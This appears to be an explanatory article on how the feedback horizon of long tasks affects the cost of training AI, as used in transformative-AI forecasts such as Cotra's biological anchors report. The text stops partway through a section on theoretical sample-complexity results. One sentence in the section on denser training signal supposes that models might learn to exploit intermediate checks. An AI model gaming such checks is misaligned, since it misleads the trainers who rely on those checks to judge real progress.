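# Methods that shorten the feedback horizon of long tasks, and what they mean for AI forecasts

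## What a feedback horizon is and how forecasts turn it into a training cost

In machine learning, the feedback horizon of a task is the time between an action and the signal that shows whether it was good. Someone balancing a pole on one hand sees an error in under a second, because the pole begins to tip, while someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a new factory was a mistake. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research summary by a member of the forecasting group Epoch, estimates that the feedback horizons of these two tasks differ by a factor of up to 100 million.

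The delay matters to anyone who trains an AI system on long tasks, because a learner graded only once, at the end of a year-long project, gets very little information for the computation it uses. It matters to forecasters for the same reason. Several have tried to estimate when developers will be able to afford the computation for transformative AI, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". The best-known of these forecasts is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Cotra named the horizon of the training task as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the training cost differs by seven orders of magnitude between a short horizon and a long one.

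### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment. Training changes the policy to increase the average return. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

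Pole balancing is an easy case. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every moment the pole stays up, so the return is the time until it falls, and a bad movement lowers the return almost at once. Chess is harder. *Lecture 5* (2026), a set of McGill University course slides, uses it as an example of a task with no reward until the game ends, when the player receives +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

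A program that has lost a forty-move game has only one number, the final result, for judging forty decisions. Most of the moves may have been fine, and working out which ones caused the loss is called the credit assignment problem. The program can solve it by brute force, playing enough games that good moves show up more often in wins than in losses. But each move has a small effect compared with all the others combined, so the program needs many games to detect it.

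Exploration is a separate problem from working out which actions deserve credit or blame. The program has to try different actions until some of them lead to reward. A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster will lose every game, and no method of assigning blame to particular moves will help much, because the beginner has never seen a win to learn from. Long tasks often make both problems worse, but a technique that solves one may not help with the other.

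Human chess players can tell that losing the queen was a mistake well before the game ends. A program can do something similar with a value function, a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. If the estimate drops sharply after a move, the program can learn to avoid that move without waiting for the game to end. This works only if the estimate is roughly right, and learning such an estimate also takes data.

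### Three quantities called "horizon"

Researchers use "horizon" to mean several different things, and their values can differ widely for a single system. The simplest meaning is how long one episode of the task lasts. Cotra gives about 20 minutes for a typical game of Dota 2, a team combat game that OpenAI trained a program to play.

The discount horizon is a setting inside the learning algorithm. Designers usually make distant rewards count for less than near ones, by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return then becomes

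R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount horizon is roughly 1/(1-γ) steps. With γ at 0.99 it is 100 steps: a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value, while a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. A program that makes fifteen decisions a second gets through 100 steps in just under seven seconds. In an interview that Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra gave the same figure, seven seconds, for the programs that played Atari video games in 2015.

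The discount horizon doesn't have to match the length of the task. According to Cotra's report, the Dota 2 program reached strong play with a horizon of about 2 minutes, a tenth of the game length she gives. In the interview, she estimated the horizon at five to ten minutes for the programs that played Dota 2 and the strategy game StarCraft. Her numbers are therefore approximate, but on either estimate the horizon was shorter than the game.

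Cotra's forecast uses what she calls effective horizon length, the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model has helped or hurt. Its unit is the subjective second, the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human experience. Epoch AI's illustrated summary of the report uses reading as an example. People read three or four words a second, so three or four words count as one subjective second for a language model, however fast the hardware runs.

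AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reproduces Cotra's list of what makes the effective horizon longer:

- True measures of success may be sparse.
- The substitute measures that trainers use in between may be noisy or biased.
- The consequences of a single action may take a long time to play out.
- Chance may have a large influence on those consequences.
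- Some inputs may be very rare and yet very important to performance.

Only the third item is a delay in the ordinary sense. A program that drives a car, for example, can have a short feedback horizon but a long effective horizon. Feedback on its steering comes within seconds, but if a small change to the program affects only how it handles a child running into the road, the developers may need thousands of hours of driving to find out whether the change was an improvement.

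Cotra's later account is narrower than this definition. Speaking to Filan, she separated noise from horizon. Suppose trainers reveal the right answer for only one in ten of the photographs a model is learning to label. The model will need more photographs, but it can process them all in parallel because no answer depends on the one before. A model learning to make a pot of coffee must walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour in sequence, but it then gets perfectly clear feedback. She said the coffee task has a longer horizon and less noise.

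She separated noise from sequential length for forecasting purposes. She was willing to assume that future training tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, but not that their sequential length would stay the same. It had already grown between the Atari programs and the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs, and she expected it to keep growing as developers moved to harder and more realistic work. The written definition covers both kinds of difficulty, but the forecast depends mostly on sequential length.

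A fourth usage has become common since 2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model can complete at a set success rate. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* describes METR's hope that this can serve as a common yardstick for almost any model and task. The time horizon measures what a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's quantity concerns how much data it takes to train one. A model could in principle reach a long time horizon through training that used only short feedback.

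### From horizon to cost

Cotra's forecast depends on what counts as one piece of training data. She gave Filan four possibilities. A language model predicts one word and gets immediate feedback on the prediction. A StarCraft program plays for ten minutes and then gets feedback on whether it won. A student works on a mathematics problem for an hour, then checks the answers at the back of the book. An animal lives for years before it becomes clear whether it will reproduce. Each of these yields one data point, but the learner has to run for much longer to get some than others.

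Her report turns this into a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The remaining terms give the number of samples, each of which lasts one effective horizon. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and earlier training runs. With her central value of 0.8 for α, doubling the parameters multiplies the number of samples needed by about 1.7.

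Cotra applied the formula to a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed 3 billion parameters, which with K at 1,700 implies about 65 billion samples. She also assumed 100 billion operations per subjective second and a horizon of one subjective hour, because people need hours of play to get good at a new game. The total is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at the price she used. If one second of play had been enough to judge each change to the model, the formula would have given a cost of roughly $60,000.

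As a rough example at the scale of transformative AI, suppose a model performs 1e15 FLOP per subjective second, Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, and needs 1e13 training samples. If each sample lasts one subjective second, training takes 1e15 × 1 × 1e13 = 1e28 FLOP. If each lasts 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, it takes 1e31 FLOP, and at 1,000,000 seconds, about eleven and a half days, it takes 1e34. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the run with one-second samples would cost $100 billion and the run with 1,000-second samples would cost $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output.

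The formula assumes that training compute is proportional to H, so doubling the horizon doubles the compute. Cotra illustrates this with a deliberately artificial example. If someone inserted a blank screen between every two frames of a video game, a model would have to process twice as much data to learn the same thing. For real tasks, compute may not grow in proportion to the horizon.

For her actual forecast, Cotra used a larger model, with a median of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e14 parameters. She considered every horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divided that range into three parts of equal width on a logarithmic scale.

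| Range | Effective horizon length (subjective time) | Median horizon | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | about 32 seconds | about 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds | about 9 hours | about 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 seconds (about 32 years) | about 1 year | about 1e38 FLOP |

The report gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this must be a mistake, since that is the median of the medium range and Epoch AI gives the boundary as 1,000,000 seconds. Cotra chose the bottom of the scale to match the shortest-horizon problems of 2020, such as predicting the next word. The top of the scale is longer than a human in the ancestral environment would have needed to grow up and reproduce. The median horizon is a million times longer in the long range than in the short range, which accounts for nearly all of the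 difference in training cost.

Long horizons would also make training at human speed too slow. If each sample took a subjective year, Cotra expected that developers would have to run the model thousands of times a second to finish training in a reasonable time.

A forecaster converts a training cost into a date by estimating when somebody will be able to pay it. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's assumptions, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025. Together these trends double the effective size of the largest affordable training run roughly every nine months. A horizon 1,000 times longer therefore delays the forecast date by about eight years, and by more once spending reaches its ceiling. According to Astral Codex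 Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, growth has been faster than Cotra assumed, so the same increase in horizon now adds a shorter delay.

Forecasters disagree about whether to apply that factor at all. Some would apply it for the full horizon, because they think some essential abilities, such as learning a new profession over months, can be trained only with feedback that takes months to arrive. Others would assume short feedback loops, because they expect developers to find ways to teach most of what matters through feedback that arrives in seconds or minutes. Cotra moved closer to this position in August 2022. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes, on evidence that its author calls weak, that quantitative forecasts should leave out horizon length, because nobody can measure it accurately enough or say how far training methods will reduce it.

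## The case that long feedback loops multiply training cost

Forecasters who would charge training for the full feedback horizon start from how little a learner finds out from one long attempt.

### Information per hour of training

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score therefore carries at most one bit. If the learner succeeds with probability p, the average information in the score is

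−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This equals one bit when the learner succeeds half the time. It is only about 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1% or 99%, because the outcome is easy to predict.

Developers train language models mainly by next-token prediction, which gives feedback far more often than training on long tasks. The model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits of information for most of a training run. The maximum is about 16 bits at the start, when the model has not yet learned which tokens are common, and it falls as the model gets better at predicting the text.

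The table below compares the two kinds of training on one scale. It assumes that a model reads 3.5 tokens per subjective second, roughly human reading speed, and that long episodes run 24 hours a day.

| Training signal | Maximum information per subjective hour | Compared with next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | about 38,000 bits | – |
| Pass or fail after one minute | 60 bits | about 600 times less |
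| Pass or fail after one day | 0.04 bits | about 900,000 times less |
| Pass or fail after 30 days | 0.0014 bits | about 27 million times less |

Doubling the length of an episode doubles the computation that each bit costs, which is the same proportionality that Cotra built into her formula.

Ord estimated that reasoning models from the time of OpenAI's o1 generated more than 10,000 tokens before getting feedback on whether an answer was right, so they received less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed that each attempt takes a million tokens. At that length, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as next-token prediction. He also quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who warned that training on month-long projects would yield only "one bit of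 learning per month".

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay on his podcast's website that the information a learner gets per FLOP is the number of samples per FLOP multiplied by the bits per sample. Long episodes reduce the first number, and a low success rate reduces the second. In his example, an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The model gains about 17 bits if the trainer reveals that the answer is "blue", but about 0.0002 bits on average if the trainer says only whether a random guess was right.

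Hard long tasks require a lot of computation per attempt and provide little feedback. If a model almost never completes a month-long project, each attempt uses a month of computation and yields much less than one bit of information. Trainers can raise the success rate by starting with easier tasks, but they still have to run long episodes once they reach the long tasks.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A score that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

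*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts more emphasis on that difference. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. The essay argues that this works because every bit of reward concerns the task itself and a well-prepared model needs only a small change. It accepts that the shortage of bits is real and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. The information argument is therefore strongest for long tasks that require a lot the model doesn't already know.

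### One score for many decisions

A single final score also makes credit assignment harder. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, uses the same return to adjust the probability of every action in the episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that takes ten actions before reaching a goal. The method makes all ten more likely, even if some were mistakes, so it needs many more episodes to average out the errors.

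For an episode of T actions, the method estimates how to change the model's parameters with

ĝ = r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where r is the final score and each g is the change that would make one of the actions more likely. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) derives an upper bound on the variance of this estimate, for scores between 0 and 1. If the typical size of each g does not depend on the length of the task, the bound grows in proportion to T. The learner may then need to average over proportionally more episodes for each update. Since every episode is also longer, a task with ten times as many actions could cost up to a hundred times as much per update.

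A learner needs more attempts when each decision has less effect on the outcome. Suppose a project succeeds about half the time, and one decision raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The learner needs roughly 400 attempts, half with each choice, before the difference reaches two standard errors. If the decision raises the chance by only 1 percentage point, the learner needs about 40,000. It can use the same attempts to judge other decisions, but it still has to run every attempt.

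*The Variance of Thought* (2026) shows theoretically that after a learner has tried a good action, the number of episodes it needs to estimate that action's value can grow exponentially with the number of steps remaining. The paper uses this result to argue for judging actions locally, before the episode ends.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, describes a software engineering set-up in which models averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. A turn is one response from the model and the environment's reaction to it. If a failed attempt gets only a single final score, a wrong move on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower with 100 turns than with one.

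Yet Zhang also writes that the horizon alone does not determine how much the variance grows. The growth also depends on how the adjustments for different actions are correlated, which episodes the model tends to produce, and the baseline, an expected score that the method subtracts from the actual one. The hundredfold figure is therefore a rough calculation under simple assumptions. A hundred-turn task that depends on one choice of tool could take fewer attempts to learn than a ten-turn task with ten equally minor decisions. The noise argument is a reason to expect training on longer tasks to cost more, but measuring how much more requires experiments that vary only the horizon.

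### Learning to learn

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Whether it replaced workers across much of the economy or took over the hardest parts of research and engineering, it would meet problems that its training data did not fully cover.

Machine learning in 2020 was far less efficient than that. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading, and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. By Cotra's count, the StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals need a few years.

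Developers train such models by stochastic gradient descent, a hand-written procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts. Researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, and she doubted they could design a replacement that learned as efficiently as people do.

She expected developers to use meta-learning instead, which means training a model to be good at learning. Gradient descent still adjusts the parameters, but the model develops its own, more efficient way of learning new skills. The horizon is long because trainers might have to let the model spend months of subjective time learning a profession to find out whether a small change has made it better at learning one.

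Cotra based her estimate of the effective horizon of meta-learning on evolution. Natural selection probably shaped animals' ability to learn over a period when a typical generation lasted months or years, and she took that generation length as a "naive" default. Her estimate concerned the length of each sample. She treated the hypothesis that training would need as much computation as evolution as separate and less likely.

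She sketched two forms the training could take. Copies of a model might compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Or a model might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

Long episodes could account for most of the training cost even if they were a small share of the samples. Suppose 99% of samples last one second and 1% last a year. The average sample then lasts more than three and a half days, so training costs about 300,000 times as much as it would with one-second samples alone.

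Cotra at first leaned most towards the view that long samples would dominate, but she ended up very uncertain. She also modelled a case in which skills with longer horizons need less data. One-second skills take a fixed share of the data, ten-second skills take the same share of what is left, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. The forecast depends heavily on how much of a long skill a model can learn from shorter ones.

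Her premise about data efficiency still has support. Patel (2026) writes in *The sample efficiency black hole* that it is unclear whether training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and attributes progress more to broader and better data.

The argument that slow human learning implies long training episodes is weaker. An apprentice may need a year to learn a trade but shows some improvement within days, and trainers might be able to reward a model for similar early progress. The comparison with evolution makes long horizons plausible, but it doesn't show that shorter ones would fail.

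### Practising tasks that take years

Models cannot practise some long tasks in large numbers, however much computation a developer can buy. AI Futures Project lists founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as examples. Language models became good at predicting words by doing it billions of times. A billion ten-hour video games would take more than a million years of play, and a billion different games do not exist. A million copies of a model working at once would need a thousand years to complete a billion year-long business projects.

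Faster computers shorten a feedback loop only when the environment can speed up too. A simulated game can run much faster than real time, but a task that depends on customers or voters has to wait for them to respond. Cotra recognized that a model sped up enough to get through years-long episodes could get only a tiny proportion of its data from interaction with people.

Shorter tasks can also have this problem. In June 2025, also on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel gave the example of an AI agent that uses ordinary computer software to prepare a tax return. The agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can check the result, and it has to process images, which takes more computation than processing text. He expected this to slow progress, and gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028.

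Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that developers could probably reach very high performance despite poor data efficiency. They could build many practice environments and spend heavily on computation where feedback is scarce. They could also afford to give a model far more training than a person gets, because they train it once and then use many copies. On this account, training models on long tasks can remain expensive and still be worth the money.

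### What the view concedes and predicts

Cotra expected even models with short training horizons to automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service and routine coding.

She also accepted that trainers could shorten the horizon of harder tasks. They could teach a model the short reasoning steps behind a long decision, then have it chain them together. They could also reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. In the interview with Filan, she said trainers could make the coffee task easier by rewarding each step in the right direction.

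She expected these methods to take time to develop, and thought reducing the effective horizon to a few subjective minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. AI Futures Project likewise observes that people handle big projects as a series of smaller goals, using skills such as planning, memory and organization.

People who hold this view expect part of the difficulty to remain even with good tools. Trainers can check each stage of a business plan separately, but they may not find out whether it was the right plan until the business succeeds or fails. Proponents therefore expect training on long tasks to stay expensive, and AI to improve faster at work with quick, automatic checks than at equally difficult work with slow results.

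Ord also expects reinforcement learning to keep producing deep ability in the areas that developers choose to train, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as developers scaled up next-token prediction. If a model handled months-long projects well after training only on hour-long ones, that would be strong evidence against counting the full length of a task when estimating training cost.

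## The case that transformative training will use short feedback loops

Forecasters who expect short feedback loops mostly accept that training a model on months-long tasks would be very expensive, but they doubt that anyone would train one that way. Developers pay for their own training runs, so they look for the cheapest method that works. These forecasters therefore think an estimate should use that method's cost, even if the most obvious method costs a million times as much.

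### Pricing the cheapest method

Cotra's 2020 report already gave some weight to shorter feedback loops. She assigned each route to transformative AI a weight, which one can read as the probability that it is the cheapest route that works. She put 20% on short horizons, 30% on medium and 15% on long. The rest went to other ways of estimating the cost and to the possibility that no route would work. She treated long horizons as a conservative default, because training directly on year-long tasks might succeed but researchers had several ways to improve on it.

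The more ideas researchers have for shortening the feedback loop, the better the chance that one of them works. If five methods each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the chances are probably not independent, because all five methods could fail if models learn something from long tasks that no short signal captures.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report in 2020, gave more weight to shorter horizons, putting 30% on short, 40% on medium and 10% on long. He argued that if training a model to learn efficiently needed a huge amount of computation, developers could train it directly on some transformative task with a shorter horizon. Even in scientific research, which he used as a hard case, a scientist who took a full year to produce the equivalent of one data point would work about 2,000 hours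 at 40 hours a week, or 7 million seconds. That is near the bottom of Cotra's long range, and Shah thought the estimate was much too high.

His calculation lowers the upper limit on the feedback horizon, but the actual horizon could still be long. Seven million seconds is almost a quarter of the one-year median for Cotra's long range, and millions of times longer than the horizon for predicting a word.

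Shah gave a stronger reason in a later exchange of comments. Developers could train a model mostly on next-token prediction and then fine-tune it (train it a little further) on the long task they care about. If the fine-tuning needed little computation, the average horizon over the whole run would be short even though the final task was long. Although Shah expected short horizons, his median date for transformative AI was about 2055, slightly later than Cotra's, because he expected developers to spend less and to lose time making their systems reliable.

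### Cotra's 2022 update

When Cotra wrote her report, she pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost all the work people do remotely, especially scientific research. By August 2022 she thought a model could be transformative if it automated most of the work in machine learning research and engineering, because AI systems that made AI development many times faster would soon lead to systems that could automate the rest of science. For example, if the field needed ten more years of human work to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped it up tenfold would cut that to about one year.

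This lower bar reduced her estimates of both the model's size and its horizon. A model that does AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, because developers can give it far more relevant examples than any person sees. These include public code, their companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes and exercises generated by slightly smaller models. Cotra also pointed out that code contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind a result. Machine learning has a fairly well-defined set of small design changes to try, so a system could make some progress by brute-force search.

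She therefore added another anchor, her term for a reference point for estimating training compute. This one is based on the assumption that training a transformative model takes about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Each sample lasts about 1 subjective second, compared with about 32 seconds in the middle of her earlier short-horizon range. By her formula, this change alone cuts training compute by a factor of about 32.

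The new anchor allows for training beyond text prediction. Cotra thought developers would most likely add reinforcement learning, but with many orders of magnitude less data than the original training run. The anchor was one reason she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. Other reasons included a higher estimate of how much computation a dollar bought.

She stood by her claim that efficient learning is expensive to train. In the two years since her report, she had seen little evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to master skills that take people a long time to learn, or that ordinary training could match human data efficiency without that step. She still expected AI systems to eventually learn new skills efficiently, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research.

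Two apparent counterexamples did not persuade Cotra. Language models could translate sentences after seeing a couple of examples, but they already knew both languages and only had to recognize what the user wanted. EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, took a couple of hours per game to learn facts such as which way the paddle moves. She thought a person would see what was going on in 15 to 60 seconds. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since an adult already knows a lot about moving objects. She said she would be more impressed by a model that had trained on many video games and could then play an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours.

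By November 2023, Cotra had moved further. In *AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues), a written discussion among forecasters, she described language models trained on short horizons, plus "tinkering", as more like the default than one possibility among several. She still thought models were much worse than people at learning from new experience, but she thought developers could compensate because the models already had so much knowledge of human disciplines and could record lessons in an external memory to consult later.

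Cotra called her change of mind about efficient learning "heavily entangled" with her new focus on automating AI research. If automated research would not speed up progress much, the first transformative systems might have to handle a wider range of unfamiliar work, and the argument for long horizons would be somewhat stronger again.

Habryka, who moderated the discussion, questioned whether extra AI engineers would help much if progress came mainly from using more computation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, replied that better algorithms accounted for roughly half of progress. He thought his team could work about ten times faster with AI engineers that could do a remote employee's job at ten times human speed. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up only after companies had spent time improving such systems and reorganizing work around them.

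### Small problems with quick answers

Cotra credited Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, with helping to change her mind about short horizons. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview from June 2023, Shulman explained how AI systems could produce much of their own training signal. A model writes many unit tests, which are small automatic checks on whether code behaves correctly, and then tries to write programs that pass them. Running the programs shows at once which attempts worked, without a person having to grade them.

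The model can also learn to pick the problems that teach it the most, which are those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Shulman compared this with AlphaZero, a board-game program that always had an opponent of equal skill because it played against itself. He said a company could never pay its staff to write a billion programming problems, but it could have AI systems write them.

He expected early AI systems that do research to have weaknesses, which developers could offset by calling a cheap model thousands of times on small problems. They could take a majority vote among its answers or use the model to guide a search through possible solutions. Computer science suits this approach because a model can run tests and prove theorems entirely on a computer, whereas a mistake by a model learning to drive could kill someone.

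Patel asked whether research gives such quick feedback, since a researcher might have to spend $10 million on a trial run to test a new idea for training models. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive. He suggested building up a model's research ability on small mathematics and programming problems and on small neural networks, then relying on the model to generalize.

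That last step needs separate evidence. Training on unit tests can teach a model to write correct code, but not to judge which experiment is worth $10 million. Some ideas that help small networks stop helping at larger scales, and a model that had practised only on small networks might not learn to recognize them.

### A small amount of long training

Kokotajlo accepted that developers might need some training on long tasks, but thought a small amount would be enough, as a "cherry on top" of short-horizon training. In his example, a developer trains a model on 100 trillion short predictions and then on 100 million or fewer tasks that each last a million seconds. The table below shows why the number of long tasks matters, assuming each short prediction lasts one subjective second.

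| Million-second tasks added to 100 trillion short predictions | Total processing in subjective seconds | Compared with short predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1e14 | – |
| 100 million | 2e14 | 2 times as much |
| 1 trillion | 1e18 | about 10,000 times as much |
| 100 trillion | 1e20 | about 1 million times as much |

With Kokotajlo's numbers, only one sample in a million is long, but the long samples account for half the computation. The average horizon is about two seconds. If he underestimated the number of long samples by a factor of 10,000, training would take thousands of times more computation than he expected. He based his estimate of that number on judgement, not measurements.

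Even the small amount is large in practice. A million copies of a model working at human speed would need just over three years to complete 100 million such tasks.

Shah rejected one argument for Kokotajlo's view, which is that people must learn on a horizon of about a second because the human brain adjusts itself constantly. In Shah's view, the horizon is a property of the task, and how often a learner updates is a poor guide to how hard the task is to learn. A forecaster who sets the horizon to one second for every task needs another way to account for the difference between summarizing a document and working as a personal assistant.

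Kokotajlo also conceded a point that weakens the economic premise of this view. For three years he had assumed that if there was a fastest route to advanced AI, at least one company would pursue it enthusiastically. By 2023 he thought this was wrong, and that a lack of conviction and the amount of detailed work could hold companies back. He expected this to delay advanced AI by a few years, with little change in the computation required. Still, a forecast based on the best available method has to allow time for developers to find it and get it working.

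### Denser signal and less long-horizon training

People who hold this view often combine two claims that could be true or false independently. One is that trainers can give a model more frequent signal while it works on a long task. The other is that, after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), a model needs little training on long tasks at all. Cotra's formula can be extended to show the difference:

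total processing = (short samples × short horizon) + (long samples × long horizon)

More frequent feedback shortens the horizon. Suppose a project lasts a million seconds and trainers can check the work every thousand seconds. If each check were as useful as a final result, one project would supply a thousand samples, and Kokotajlo's 100 million samples would take only 100,000 projects. A model that needs less long-horizon training also needs fewer long samples, even if each one still ends with a single score. Shulman's unit tests support the claim about more frequent feedback. Kokotajlo's estimate, Cotra's new anchor and Shulman's suggestion that models could generalize from small problems all depend on models needing less long-horizon training.

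If models scored better on the intermediate checks but completed no more projects for the same amount of computation, that would be evidence against the claim that denser signal helps. This could happen if the checks predicted the final result poorly, or if models learned to exploit them. If gains appeared only on tasks that are easy to check automatically, the claim would still hold, but only for those tasks.

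Software already shows signs of such a limit. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take people years or decades. The prediction covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted length was tasks that take people hours or days. This fits the idea that frequent checks make long tasks easier to learn. But a model can also use those checks to correct mistakes while it works, so success on these tasks doesn't show how much the checks helped in training.

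The claim that models need little long-horizon training would be doubtful if models trained on short tasks did much worse on longer ones and improved only after a lot of practice at full length. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could do software tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability in early 2026, well ahead of the pace implied by the essay's earlier forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year. We can't count this rapid progress as evidence for short training without knowing how long the model's training tasks were.

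Developers' spending is weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably did not use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected better returns from more reinforcement learning than from more pretraining. That counts against the idea that training after pretraining will stay negligible. It is less informative about feedback horizons, because a company can spend heavily on reinforcement learning with short tasks.

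In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if the companies were close to building a system that learned as people do. In June 2025, he had complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that language models did not improve with experience as an employee would. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with them for his own editing work, and rated them five out of ten even on short, self-contained writing tasks.

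This is consistent with Cotra's 2022 argument, since she expected the first transformative systems to be inefficient learners with a lot of specialized training. But her argument holds only if developers can prepare a model in advance for most of what AI research requires. The more often the research requires skills that nobody anticipated, the more a developer would gain from training the model to learn on the job, and Cotra had found little evidence that this could be done cheaply.

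## What theory says about horizon length and the number of samples needed

A longer task can require more compute to train on because each attempt takes longer, the learner needs more attempts, or both. Cotra's formula includes only the first effect, while the argument from noise implies both. Theorists have studied the number of attempts separately, in games simple enough to allow proofs.

Such a game has S possible states, or situations, and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. H is the number of steps, not Cotra's effective horizon length. A table gives the probability of each next state after each action, so researchers call the game a tabular Markov decision process. The learner starts without knowing these probabilities and plays episodes until it finds a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best possible.

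When H is 1, the game is a contextual bandit, such as choosing an advertisement for each visitor to a website. The learner then needs on the order of SA/ε² episodes. It has to try every action in every state about 1/ε² times, because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations.

### The 2018 conjecture

In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether longer episodes necessarily require more samples. Researchers regarded long-horizon problems as very hard, yet the best guarantees of the time seemed to depend only superficially on the horizon. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions hid the difficulty. Most proofs limited the reward for each step to 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so no single step of a thousand-step episode could matter much. They proposed capping only the total reward, at 1,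 so that a single step could provide all of it, as when a project is rewarded only at the end.

They conjectured that under this rule a learner needs at least on the order of SAH/ε² episodes. This fitted the known results. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) compares earlier efficient algorithms, and every guarantee in that comparison grows at least in proportion to H. Small errors can also add up over more steps in long episodes. If the conjecture were true, the amount of processing would grow with the square of a task's length, as the noise argument also suggests.

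### Answers to the conjecture

Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted it in 2020 with an algorithm that needs about S⁵A⁴/ε³ episodes, times powers of log H. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the proof relies on using episodes played under one policy to help evaluate others. The algorithm builds a finite list of policies guaranteed to include a nearly optimal one. The list's length grows as a power of H, but the number of episodes needed to evaluate the policies grows only with the logarithm of that length.

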